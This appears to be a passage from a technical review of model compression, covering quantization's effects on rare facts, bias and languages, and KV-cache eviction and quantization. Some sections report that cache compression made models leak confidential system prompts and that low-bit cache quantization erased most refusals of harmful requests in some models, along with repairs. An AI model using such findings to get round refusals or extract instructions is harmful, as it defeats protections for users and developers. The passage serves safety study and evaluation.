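The results may differ from Wu's because the two teams compressed different things. Chen and colleagues left the main network intact, including whatever it uses to make plausible guesses, and damaged the part that stores specific facts. DeepSeek had also stored far more rare facts before compression, so it had more to lose. The damage is small at slightly higher precision. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 2-bit tables lowered DeepSeek's PopQA score from 44.2% to 43.7%.

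Quantization can also harm knowledge of rare words. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, the models with fewer than 2 billion weights gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before quantization. All eight small models tested on both rare and common words lost more definitions of the rare ones, and the difference was significant in six. Most models above 3 billion weights kept their definitions.

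The small models could often still use a word grammatically when they could no longer define it. A quantized Granite model with about a billion weights responded that "dirge", a mournful song, was not a recognised English word. When asked to use the word, it wrote a fluent sentence that got the meaning wrong, about people who decided to "take a dirge through Europe" and see its cities.

Singh and colleagues argue that their findings do not conflict with Wu's, because Wu's team measured the popularity of entities and used models with 8 to 9 billion weights, a size at which words were also robust. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Wu's Llama lost 53% of its correct PopQA answers under 3-bit GPTQ. The difference in task may matter more, because a question about an obscure person may have only a few likely answers, while the definition of a rare word can seldom be guessed from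 the word itself.

### Large shifts in small groups

The third part of Wu's study measured how often a model scores a stereotypical answer above its alternative. On WinoBias, the overall rate could stay level while the rates for male and female pronouns changed in opposite directions. Under 3-bit OmniQuant, Llama's preference for the stereotype rose by about 6 points on examples with male pronouns and fell by about 4 on those with female pronouns. Removing 15% of Llama's layers changed the two rates by about +7 and −9 points, respectively.

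Both shifts could come from a general preference for male-dominated occupations rather than a stronger link between gender and occupation, as with the Llama-based DeepSeek model in Marcuzzi's WinoBias test.

On BBQ, Qwen's preference for stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome rose from 37.5% to 75.0% after the model lost 10% of its layers, while the overall rate fell by 1.2 points. The 95% interval for the 37.5-point rise runs from −17.3 to +74.4 points.

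Such an interval gives the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data, which here includes a moderate fall, no change and a very large rise. The result therefore does not establish either that the bias increased or that the model is safe for this group, which is a reason to collect more questions.

The paper gives no sample size, but all the published percentages for this group are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests about 16 questions. A rise from 37.5% to 75.0% would then mean that 6 stereotyped answers became 12. If exactly six answers flipped, and each was equally likely to flip either way, all six would move towards the stereotype about once in 64 tries. That would be unlikely in a single planned comparison, but the researchers listed the ten largest changes among dozens of groups and about a hundred compressed models, and a search that large would turn up many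 such coincidences.

The same caution applies when an interval excludes zero. Llama's preference for the stereotype about female secretaries fell by 53.1 points under one kind of pruning, with a 95% interval from −77.7 to −14.1. Such an interval is reliable for a comparison chosen in advance, but it tends to overstate the effect when the result is picked for being the largest of many. A result is more likely to be the largest if chance pushed it in the same direction as any real change.

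Seeing an effect repeatedly can make it somewhat more credible. Qwen's score for Down's syndrome also rose when it lost 5% or 15% of its layers, and Gemma's rose at 15% and 25%. However, these tests used the same few questions, and the versions of each model are missing mostly the same layers, so the results are far from independent. Wu and colleagues say that stronger claims about subgroups would need sample sizes and a correction for picking the largest effects.

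### Languages with little training data

With a rare language, unlike a rare fact, the model has seen few examples of the grammar and vocabulary as well as of particular facts. The tokenizer also tends to split the language's words into many small pieces. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists both problems, along with complex word forms, as reasons models start out weaker in such languages. A larger loss in these languages would seriously harm users, but it would not by itself be evidence of a shortcut.

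The first broad study was *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), by Marchisio, Dash and colleagues. It covered four models with 8 to 103 billion weights. In the largest, the simplest 4-bit quantization lowered scores by an average of 0.7% in languages with Latin script and 1.9% in the others. Losses also tended to be larger in languages with less text in mC4, a public web collection used as a proxy for the unpublished training data.

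The study can't separate the two explanations because the two groups of languages hardly overlap in how much text they had in mC4. The four languages in non-Latin scripts had 26 to 164 gigabytes, and the five in Latin script had 146 to 433. None of the languages was truly short of text, and Marchisio and colleagues expected larger losses in languages that were.

Human ratings showed real damage overall but not which languages suffered most. The study became known for reporting that a 1.7% drop in Japanese on automatic tests corresponded to a 16.0% drop in human ratings, but the two figures are on different scales. The 16.0% drop means that raters preferred the 4-bit model's answer 42% of the time, where two equal models would each get 50%. With 150 prompts per language, chance alone would typically move the reported drop by about 8 percentage points. French, which uses Latin script, had a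 similar drop of 16.6%, and the averages for the two groups of scripts were almost the same.

A newer study, *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026), includes lower-resource languages. It tested small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models on a ten-option exam in eight languages. The table covers the larger model of each family. Guessing would score 10%, so the table also shows how much of the margin above 10% remained at 4 bits.

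| Language | Gemma 4 E4B | Margin kept | Qwen 3.5 4B | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.5% → 61.2% | 92% | 66.0% → 66.2% | 100% |
| Hindi | 56.8% → 52.9% | 92% | 3.6% → 1.5% | (below chance) |
| Arabic | 48.6% → 37.2% | 70% | 55.4% → 52.7% | 94% |
| Swahili | 49.2% → 42.0% | 82% | 29.9% → 23.0% | 65% |
| Yoruba | 23.0% → 18.2% | 63% | 3.6% → 2.4% | (below chance) |

Swahili lost more points than English in all four models that Soualhi tested, and Yoruba lost much of its small margin in Gemma. Script is a poor predictor of these losses, since Arabic lost a lot in Gemma but little in Qwen, and Hindi lost no more than English in Gemma.

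Qwen had already failed in Hindi at full precision, so the result that Soualhi describes as a collapse is almost no evidence about the effect of quantization. A score far below 10% means that the model often did not produce a valid option. Some of the other losses may also be failures of format rather than knowledge.

The quantization method in that study uses no calibration sample, so English calibration text cannot have caused the differences, though it may contribute to them with other methods. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that a multilingual sample gave a quantized Llama 3.1 8B its lowest average perplexity across ten languages. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra multilingual loss in Llama 3.3 70B with English calibration text, and no significant benefit from text in other languages. The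 results may differ because the larger model tolerates more quantization error.

In *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), Thomas reports that 3-bit GPTQ raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English, in models with fewer than 4 billion weights. Adding a small set of correction weights for each language recovered 70% to 83% of the perplexity loss in languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual exam. Measuring perplexity alone would therefore overstate the recovery.

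## What does a model lose when its cache is compressed?

Compressing a model's KV cache damages what the model has stored about the current prompt, including the instructions in it, but leaves intact the weights, which hold what it learned in training. In published tests, models with compressed caches followed some instructions and ignored others, and lost much more accuracy in arithmetic than in general knowledge. Rounding the cache to 4 bits made one model comply with 15% of the harmful requests it had refused, although its perplexity barely changed. None of these tests measured reliance on spurious cues.

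### How eviction policies choose tokens

Most eviction policies score every cached token and keep the best. Researchers often compare five policies, which differ mainly in the score.

StreamingLLM chooses which tokens to keep by position alone. It keeps the first four and the most recent ones, and discards the rest. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) explains why the first tokens matter. Attention weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and models learn to put the surplus on the first tokens, which all later tokens can see. On one book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the last 1,020. The meaning of the first four tokens hardly matters, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

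H2O (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds up the attention each token has received so far. It keeps the tokens with the highest totals and a window of recent tokens, usually in equal numbers. Words that often occur alongside other words in ordinary text tend to have high totals. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) points out that a running total favours early tokens, because they have had more time to collect attention.

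When the cache is full, the TOVA policy discards the token that receives the least attention from the newest token, averaged over the heads of a layer. In a cache with room for 256 tokens, tokens stayed for 249 steps on average, but possessive endings such as "'s" stayed for 1,134. A token can therefore stay in the cache for reasons that have little to do with how much information it carries.

SnapKV, from Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, compresses the prompt once, before the model starts to answer. It proceeds in four steps:

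1. Take the last few tokens of the prompt (16 in one experiment).
2. In each attention head, add up the attention they give to every earlier token.
3. Smooth these totals over neighbouring tokens, so that the policy does not keep the country code of a phone number and drop the rest.
4. Keep the tokens with the highest totals, along with the last few tokens themselves.

Li and colleagues found that SnapKV selected different cache entries to keep when given different instructions about the same document. It can therefore adapt to the user's question, but only if the question is already in the prompt when the cache is compressed.

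K-Norm keeps the tokens with the shortest keys, without using attention. A key's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that short keys usually receive the most attention, even though a short key should usually match a query less strongly. This is apparently because their few large entries line up with many different queries. Keeping the longest keys instead reduced accuracy at finding one sentence in a long text almost to zero, which was worse than with random eviction.

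### One prompt under two policies

The following prompt has 20 tokens if each word counts as one: "Help me choose a hotel. Step-free only. Lodge has ramps. Five-star Plaza has stairs. Five-star Plaza has pools. Which one?" The right answer is Lodge. The step-free requirement appears once, and the irrelevant "five-star" appears twice.

The table shows what StreamingLLM and H2O keep with a budget of ten tokens. H2O keeps the last five words and the five others with the highest attention totals. The totals are invented, on the assumption that the second "five-star Plaza" attends strongly to the first.

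| Part of the prompt | Attention total of each word | StreamingLLM keeps | H2O keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help me choose a hotel. | 7.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 1.2 | Help me choose a | Help, hotel |
| Step-free only. | 0.7, 0.5 | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| Lodge has ramps. | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| Five-star Plaza has stairs. | 1.4, 1.3, 0.3, 0.5 | (nothing) | Five-star Plaza |
| Five-star Plaza has pools. | 1.0 for "five-star", the rest recent | Five-star Plaza has pools | Five-star Plaza has pools |
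| Which one? | (recent) | Which one | Which one |

Both policies drop the requirement and the only hotel that meets it. StreamingLLM drops them because of their position in the text, and H2O drops them because other words received more attention.

Small changes to the example can alter which words are kept. If "step-free" had a total of 1.1, H2O would keep it and drop the second "five-star". If the requirement came just before "Which one?", StreamingLLM would keep it but drop the names of both hotels. Real policies also choose separately for each layer, and often for each head, so a word may be kept in some and dropped in others. The model computed the stored values for "Which one" while it still had the whole prompt, so they may contain some trace of the requirement.

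### Instructions that fade first

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, a paper from UCLA, tested all five policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. It used 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a given language or staying within a word limit. Only the instructions were compressed, before the model answered.

As StreamingLLM evicted more tokens, models got worse at following some kinds of instruction much sooner than others. In prompts with several instructions, Llama almost always answered in the requested language when the policy evicted few tokens, but this ability declined quickly as evictions increased. Some instructions are harder to follow when parts of them are missing, but that can't be the only reason, because the ranking of the instruction types changed sooner in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with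 one. The ranking also depended on the eviction policy and the model, so a developer cannot assume that results for one combination hold for another.

The other reason is that a policy discards a larger share of one instruction than of another, which the researchers call eviction bias. They studied it with system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Each prompt contained an instruction to keep the prompt confidential and an instruction about how to answer. They compressed the prompt, then either gave the model an ordinary task or asked it to reveal its instructions.

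When the confidentiality instruction came first, the models mostly kept answering in the required way even under heavy compression, but they soon began to reveal the prompt as compression increased. At the highest compression they revealed less, because they had lost the prompt's text. A low leakage score can therefore mean either that the model is obeying the instruction or that it has lost the text it was told to keep confidential. When the order was reversed, the models instead soon stopped answering in the required way.

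Counts of the surviving tokens largely explain this. When the confidentiality instruction came first, StreamingLLM and SnapKV kept far more of the second instruction. StreamingLLM did so because it is designed to keep recent tokens. SnapKV probably has the same bias here because the user's question has not arrived yet, so the tokens that determine what it keeps belong to the last instruction. H2O also tended to keep more of the later instruction. The version in this study divides each token's attention total by the number of tokens after it, which removes the advantage that Oren's team described for early tokens.

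K-Norm discarded nearly the same share of each instruction but still did badly. Discarding evenly does not help much if the policy keeps the wrong words within each instruction.

### Two repairs for eviction bias

The UCLA team's simplest fix is to exempt chosen tokens from eviction. They kept the sentence that tells the model not to disclose its instructions and what to reply instead, and evicted more of the other tokens to stay within the same cache budget.

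Their other repair, fair eviction, keeps the same share of every instruction:

budget for one instruction = total budget × tokens in that instruction ÷ tokens in the whole prompt

If a prompt consists of two instructions of 100 and 50 tokens and the budget is 60 tokens, the instructions get 40 and 20 places. The policy then selects tokens within each instruction separately. In the hotel prompt, the two-word requirement would get one of the ten places. StreamingLLM would keep the more recent word, "only", which is useless without "step-free".

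The researchers compared the repairs by averaging the gain in following the answering instruction and the drop in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives this average when the policies evicted 40% to 70% of the tokens.

| Policy | Exemption, Llama | Exemption, Qwen | Fair eviction, Llama | Fair eviction, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SnapKV | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
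| TOVA | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| H2O | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| K-Norm | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Both repairs clearly help StreamingLLM, which had one of the strongest biases. Several of the small gains are within their margins of variation, such as the gain of 0.006 ± 0.013 from fair eviction with H2O on Llama.

Exemption works partly because the researchers knew in advance which sentence they would test. A developer would have to guess which words matter, and protecting the whole prompt would save none of the memory it uses. Fair eviction needs less guesswork, but it requires a prompt that divides cleanly into instructions of similar importance. The researchers also tried budgets between the original and the fair ones. With StreamingLLM, the original policy gave one of the best trade-offs between following instructions and leakage in 45% of the settings, compared with 75%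 for full fairness.

### Arithmetic and factual knowledge

In *Semantic Integrity Matters*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce KVFundaBench, which tests how eviction affects world knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and safety. They tested six policies on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Scores were stable as long as the cache kept more than 40% of its tokens. Below that, scores fell most in arithmetic, programming and safety, and least in world knowledge and common sense.

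The difference between tasks seems to depend on how much the model relies on the prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 50 points in arithmetic, from 29%, but by only 6 points in world knowledge. To answer a factual question, a model relies mostly on its weights, which eviction does not change.

Eviction hurt accuracy more when prompts were short. Reducing the share of tokens kept from 30% to 10% lowered arithmetic accuracy from about 50% to 5% with one worked example, and from about 75% to 50% with eight. The 5% accuracy is far below the 29% that Liu and colleagues report without any examples, so eviction had probably removed part of the question as well.

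The next table compares results on arithmetic problems, prompted with 50 worked examples, and on questions about documents. With the full cache, the model scored 82.4% on arithmetic and 45.6 on the document questions. The last two rows show methods that keep or discard whole examples instead of single tokens.

| Method | Arithmetic, 40% kept | Arithmetic, 10% kept | Documents, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
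| StreamingLLM | 80.4% | 74.3% | 40.3 |
| SnapKV | 79.4% | 68.3% | 43.4 |
| H2O | 78.3% | 51.3% | 40.8 |
| Whole examples, chosen at random | 72.5% | 51.3% | (not tested) |
| Whole examples, chosen by attention (ShotKV) | 81.1% | 80.4% | 43.6 |

With a tenth of the cache, H2O kept 90% of its score on document questions but only 62% of its accuracy in arithmetic. A developer who tested only document questions would have missed the larger drop in arithmetic. StreamingLLM did better than H2O in arithmetic, possibly because its window of recent tokens contains the last few examples in full.

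Liu and colleagues conclude that a cache should preserve complete units of meaning, and the result for their own method, ShotKV, supports this. (In the document test, ShotKV kept whole sentences.) But keeping complete examples chosen at random did no better than H2O, so the choice of examples must matter too.

A version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was more robust to cache compression than the ordinary chat version. With a tenth of the cache, its arithmetic accuracy stayed near 60%, while the chat version's fell from about 80% to 50%.

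### Lost refusals in quantized caches

A quantized cache keeps every token, so no instruction disappears completely. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer) compares two quantizers with SnapKV and with a method that merges similar tokens. KIVI, a 4-bit quantizer, gave the most stable quality across the two models tested. The amount of compression alone did not predict performance well. The tasks were document questions, summaries and learning from examples, none of which tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

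Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured refusals in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using 1,894 prompts from five sets. They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. Their main measure is

share of refusals lost = requests refused before and answered after ÷ requests refused before

The table gives this share for five of the models, along with the result of the repair that the researchers chose for each.

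| Model | Cache | Refusals lost | Lost after repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | First two layers kept at 16 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% | 7.3% | Separate step for every 64 channels |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits | 0.8% | 0.2% | Separate step for every 64 channels |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 51.6% | 7.6% | Separate step for every 64 channels |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% | 2.7% | Separate step for every 64 channels |

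No single number of bits was safe for every model. Gemma lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits but nearly all of them at 2. Even the larger Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

Mistral-7B is the most worrying case because its perplexity rose by only 3%, so a routine quality check would have missed the change. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, lost much of its general ability. At 6 bits, its perplexity was 1,803 times the original, and it followed only 16.8% of IFEval prompts, down from 69.5%. A rise in perplexity can also be a false alarm. Llama's rose to 31.0 at 3 bits, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

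Even 8 bits can be too few, depending on the number format. Xu and colleagues also tested an 8-bit format in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. This format uses more of its bits to cover a wide range of values and fewer for precision. With it, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals, about 150 times as many as with evenly spaced 8-bit levels.

### Why refusals are fragile

Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to outlier channels in the keys, which make a shared quantization step too coarse for the rest. Their formula for how much separate steps would help is

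reduction in squared error = 1 − (average squared range of the relevant channels ÷ squared range of the largest channel)

If the largest channel has a range of 10 and the channels that matter for refusing have a range of 1, the reduction is 1 − 1/100, or 99%. If the relevant channels had a range of 9, the reduction would be only 19%, because the shared step was already close to the right size for them.

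The researchers tested this by rounding one sensitive layer with a shared step and then with separate steps. Separate steps prevented all of the refusal losses in Gemma and 54.5% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. KIVI, which gives each key channel its own step, prevented 96.8% of Gemma's losses at 2 bits but 22.5% of Qwen's.

The choice of repair does not always follow from this measurement, though. Yi-1.5-9B's result was 50%, close to Qwen's, but it received the same repair as Gemma. The claim that refusal signals are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the model's representation as a whole is also uncertain, because it assumes that these signals are very weak.

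In eight of nine models, rounding only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage. Keys determine which tokens receive attention, so the main problem seems to be misdirected attention rather than lost precision in the values.

The share of refusals lost measures only how often a model starts complying with unsafe requests. A separate test measures how often it refuses harmless ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of the harmless requests, up from 2.0%. The model had largely lost the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, rather than simply becoming more willing to comply.

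### From a lost instruction to a spurious cue

When compression removes a qualifying instruction, the model can only use what remains. In the hotel prompt, that is "five-star Plaza", so the model would probably recommend Plaza. An uncompressed model given only those words would do the same, since they name no other hotel. The mistake would therefore come from missing information, even though it looks like a shortcut, and the cue need not have gained any weight.

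The cue test described earlier, which adds and removes "five-star", could measure the difference if it included another baseline, an uncompressed model given only the surviving words. If the compressed model followed "five-star" more often than that baseline, missing words alone would not explain the change. The UCLA study, KVFundaBench and the refusal audit measured whether models followed instructions, solved problems and refused requests, but did not vary a cue in this way. The distinction matters for repairs because keeping "step-free only" in the cache would correct a mistake caused by its absence, but might not help a model that has the instruction and still follows "five-star".

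## Does discarding cached tokens at random increase reliance on spurious cues?

Random eviction is more likely to remove a fact stated once than every copy of a repeated cue, so it could leave a model with the cue and no evidence against it. No published study appears to have measured whether models then follow the cue more often. Related experiments suggest that the risk is greatest when a policy can delete parts of the prompt. When random eviction keeps the whole prompt and removes only parts of the model's reasoning, accuracy is about as high as with the best policies that use scores to choose which tokens to evict.

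### Why repetition protects a cue

Suppose a policy keeps each token with probability p, independently of the others. It then removes any one copy of a word with probability 1 − p, and all m copies with probability (1 − p)^m. This gives

chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − (1 − p)^m

A longer version of the hotel prompt might include "step-free" once and describe Plaza as "five-star" five times. If each term counts as one token and the policy keeps a quarter of the tokens at random, "step-free" survives 25% of the time and at least one "five-star" survives 76% of the time. The table gives the chance of each combination.

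| | At least one "five-star" survives | No "five-star" survives |
|---|---|---|
| "Step-free" survives | 19% | 6% |
| "Step-free" does not survive | 57% | 18% |

The model is almost ten times as likely to keep only the cue as to keep only the evidence.

Random eviction keeps an average of a quarter of the cue tokens and a quarter of the evidence tokens, so the average ratio between them is still five to one. But the single evidence token is usually discarded, while at least one of the five cue tokens usually remains.

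The argument therefore applies only to cues that are repeated more often than the evidence. If the prompt mentioned the step-free requirement five times and "five-star" once, random eviction would more often remove the cue completely than the requirement. Many of the cues in earlier experiments, such as a source label or a suggested answer, appear only once.

Shortcuts learned in training are different because they are stored in the weights, which eviction does not change. If a policy deletes the sentence that identifies the woman as the engineer, the model still has its stereotype about engineers. In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) make the general point that a model has to rely on what it learned in training if the evidence has disappeared from every head and no other token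 has absorbed it.

### When only "not" disappears

Losing one word can also reverse the evidence. "Lodge is not step-free" becomes "Lodge is step-free" if the policy removes only "not". If the policy keeps each word independently with probability p, the chance of this is p³ × (1 − p), which is about 1% when it keeps a quarter of the tokens and 11% when it keeps three quarters. The reversal is more likely under mild eviction because severe eviction usually removes other parts of the sentence too.

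The tool in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) deletes common words to shorten a prompt before the model reads it, but keeps "not", "no" and "never" because losing them could change the meaning.

Evicting "not" from the cache may do less harm than deleting it from the text, because the model has already processed it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that the effect of a negation reaches the last token of the prompt in the middle layers. Removing this signal from that token alone made the model revert to its answer for the prompt without the negation in up to 48.6% of cases. Later tokens can therefore carry the negation after "not" is evicted, although their cache entries in earlier layers may not contain it.

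### Eight heads with separate draws

In each layer, every attention head that stores keys and values has its own entry for a token, and a random eviction policy can choose independently for each head whether to keep that entry. If a layer has eight such heads and each keeps its entry with probability p = 25%, the chance that at least one head keeps the token is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. But on average only two heads keep it, and 37% of the time one head or none does.

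At least one of the cue's five copies is almost certain to survive somewhere, and together they keep an average of ten entries. Separate draws therefore make the evidence almost as likely to survive as the cue, but the cue still has five times as many entries.

*NACL* (2024), which proposed an early policy of this kind, argued that most policies rely on biased local statistics of accumulated attention. It added random sampling in each head to counter this bias.

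*Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) later combined randomness with a rule that protects tokens with unusually large values. Without those tokens, models got stuck in repetitive loops. The researchers found that randomness improved accuracy by making the cache more diverse.

### Random eviction that spares the prompt

*Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether KV-cache eviction needs to score tokens at all. Its policy keeps the whole prompt, the newest tokens of the model's reasoning, and a uniform random sample of the other reasoning tokens. It draws this sample separately in each head and draws again after every 64 new tokens.

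The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with the cache limited to 1,024 tokens per head. With the full cache, the model scored 93.9%. R-KV is a policy that penalises tokens that resemble others in the cache, VaSE is the value-aware policy just described, and TriAttention predicts how much attention a token will receive later.

| Policy | Prompt not protected | Prompt protected |
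|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| VaSE | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| TriAttention | (always protects it) | 86.4% |

Protecting the prompt raised the accuracy of random eviction by more than 41 points but hardly changed that of R-KV, which already kept most of the prompt. With the prompt protected, random eviction was about as accurate as TriAttention, the best policy that scores tokens. Across four models and five sets of tasks, the difference ranged from −2.8 to +2.9 points and averaged zero. Random eviction also generated 32% to 43% more text per second than TriAttention on a busy server because it computes no scores.

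Qwen3-4B still did 6.5 points worse with random eviction than with the full cache. Scoring tokens to decide which to evict helped in a few cases. TriAttention was significantly better than random eviction for the two larger Qwen3 models on programming problems, where long prompts left less room for reasoning.

### Why reasoning tolerates random loss and prompts do not

This system repeatedly discards cached tokens at random. With the settings for MATH500, a token has about a 94% chance of being kept in each draw, so its chance of remaining after n draws is about 0.94ⁿ. This chance falls to 25% after about 23 draws, or roughly 1,500 tokens of new text. By the end of a 5,000-token solution, each head would hold only about 2% of the question's tokens if they were not protected.

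The question appears only once, at the start, so it is the oldest and least repeated text in the cache. The model tends to restate the intermediate results it still needs, so the working has a larger m in the formula than the question does.

Wang and colleagues tested whether accuracy holds up because a token dropped from one head survives in others. They made every head keep the same random positions, so a token survived in all the heads of a layer or in none. Accuracy on MATH500 was 87.1%, almost the same as the 87.4% when each head drew its positions separately. They infer that repetition in the text protects the reasoning, though they did not count how often models restate their results.

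Repetition could preserve a shortcut just as well. If a model settles early on the answer the cue suggests and keeps restating it, random eviction is likely to leave several copies of that answer. Protecting the prompt would keep the original evidence available, but the maths scores cannot show whether the model would go back to it.

### A fact that survives in only a few heads

A model may not be able to use a token that remains in the cache of only some attention heads. To measure this, Wang's team inserted a made-up fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into real reasoning by Qwen3-4B and, 1,536 tokens later, asked for the value. They kept the fact in chosen heads and removed it from all the others.

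| Heads that kept the fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 3% |
| The two best heads | 60% |
| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight heads | 99% |

The 90% chance that a token survives in at least one head therefore greatly overestimates how often the model can use a fact. Only three of the eight heads kept a usable trace of the fact on their own. With p = 25%, the chance that the two best heads both keep a given token is 6%, although other combinations of heads may also work.

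The model can apparently combine fragments of a fact held in different heads, as long as enough of them survive. When the researchers spread the fact's tokens over different heads so that no head held two consecutive ones, the model gave the right value 33% of the time, compared with 39% when the same amount of the fact survived as an intact sentence.

In another test, the text stated a passcode once, and the policy then evicted tokens 57 times before the question. Under random eviction, each head would keep a given passcode token only about 3% of the time, by the formula, and the model never recovered the passcode. With the scored policies, it succeeded 84% of the time for R-KV, 34% for VaSE, 2% for TriAttention and 0.4% for SnapKV.

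R-KV penalizes tokens that resemble others in the cache, so it probably did well because the passcode was unlike anything else there. The penalty might also help it keep "step-free" and discard surplus copies of "five-star". But TriAttention, which matched random eviction on ordinary problems, also lost the passcode, so scoring tokens does not by itself protect evidence stated once. Scored policies can also lose one part of a prompt much faster than another, as *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* found for instructions.

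Separate random draws can still be useful because different heads keep different old tokens. Among tokens 1,000 to 2,000 positions old, each head kept 19% under random eviction, and 78% survived in at least one head. The formula for eight heads predicts 81%. Under TriAttention, each head kept 13%, but only 20% survived in at least one head because the heads kept nearly the same tokens.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues use the same survival formula to explain why models can tolerate a lot of eviction and then fail suddenly. They tested eviction policies that score tokens on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Invented answers became much more common when the policies removed about 90% of the cache, and the rate rose with the share of answer tokens that had been evicted from every attention head. Models sometimes failed even when those tokens survived, so keeping the evidence was necessary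 but did not guarantee that the model would use it.

### Sampling with known probabilities

An eviction policy cannot protect the whole prompt when a document or conversation is larger than the cache budget, so it has to remove some of the user's text. One advantage of random sampling in this case is that it can provide an estimate of the error it causes.

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) treats the output of attention as an average that an eviction policy estimates from the tokens it keeps. Always keeping the highest-scoring tokens gives the same estimate every time, but it may be biased. Random sampling gives estimates that vary from draw to draw, and a correction can reduce their bias.

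Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, borrow this correction from survey statistics. Their policy always keeps the first four tokens, the 32 most recent ones and those with the highest scores. It gives every other token a probability π of survival, in proportion to its score, and records π for each token that survives. The correction is

corrected attention score = original score + log(1 ÷ π)

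This multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by 1 ÷ π, where π is the token's chance of being kept. A token with a 25% chance counts four times if it is kept, just as each person in a survey of one in four people represents four.

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a weight of 4, and each of five cue tokens has a weight of 1. Each token has a 25% chance of survival. After the correction, the evidence counts as either 0 or 16, with an average of 4, and the cue usually counts as 0, 4 or 8, with an average of 5. These averages match the original weights, so the correction removes the bias across many draws. But in three draws out of four the evidence is missing altogether, and the correction cannot restore it.

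In Qwen2.5-1.5B with a quarter of the cache kept, the median error in attention output was 3.2% for this method, 4.5% for keeping the highest-scoring tokens and 23.9% for uniform random sampling. Uniform sampling did badly here because it was applied to the prompt, which fits the results of Wang's team. On twelve other models, sampling had a lower error than keeping the highest-scoring tokens when the correction was applied, and a higher error when it was not.

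### An estimate of the error

The known probabilities also make it possible to estimate how far the output would vary from one random draw to another:

estimated variance = sum over surviving sampled tokens of [(1 − π) ÷ π²] × w² × d²

Here w is the token's uncorrected attention weight divided by the estimated total weight of the full cache, and d is the distance between the token's value and the corrected output. A token adds most to the estimate if it was unlikely to be kept, receives much attention and has a value far from the corrected output. If such a token was kept, the policy may well have deleted others like it.

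Xie and Alanwar turn the variance into an upper estimate of the error, which they call a certificate. They aimed for it to equal or exceed the real error 90% of the time, and it did so in about 97% of 12,096 comparisons on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was also loose, with a median about three times the median error when the cache kept a quarter of its tokens.

A policy that keeps tokens by a fixed rule, without using their values, cannot provide such an estimate, because changing the deleted values can change the true error without altering anything that remains in the cache. Shuffling the deleted values in a real model produced true errors from 1.4% to 89.8%, while everything the system could still observe stayed the same.

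The certificate was not a good general warning of wrong answers. Before the main runs, Xie and Alanwar had set a minimum score of 0.6 for telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. The certificate scored 0.555 on texts of 6,000 tokens and 0.572 on texts of 16,000. The model's own confidence scored between 0.73 and 0.80.

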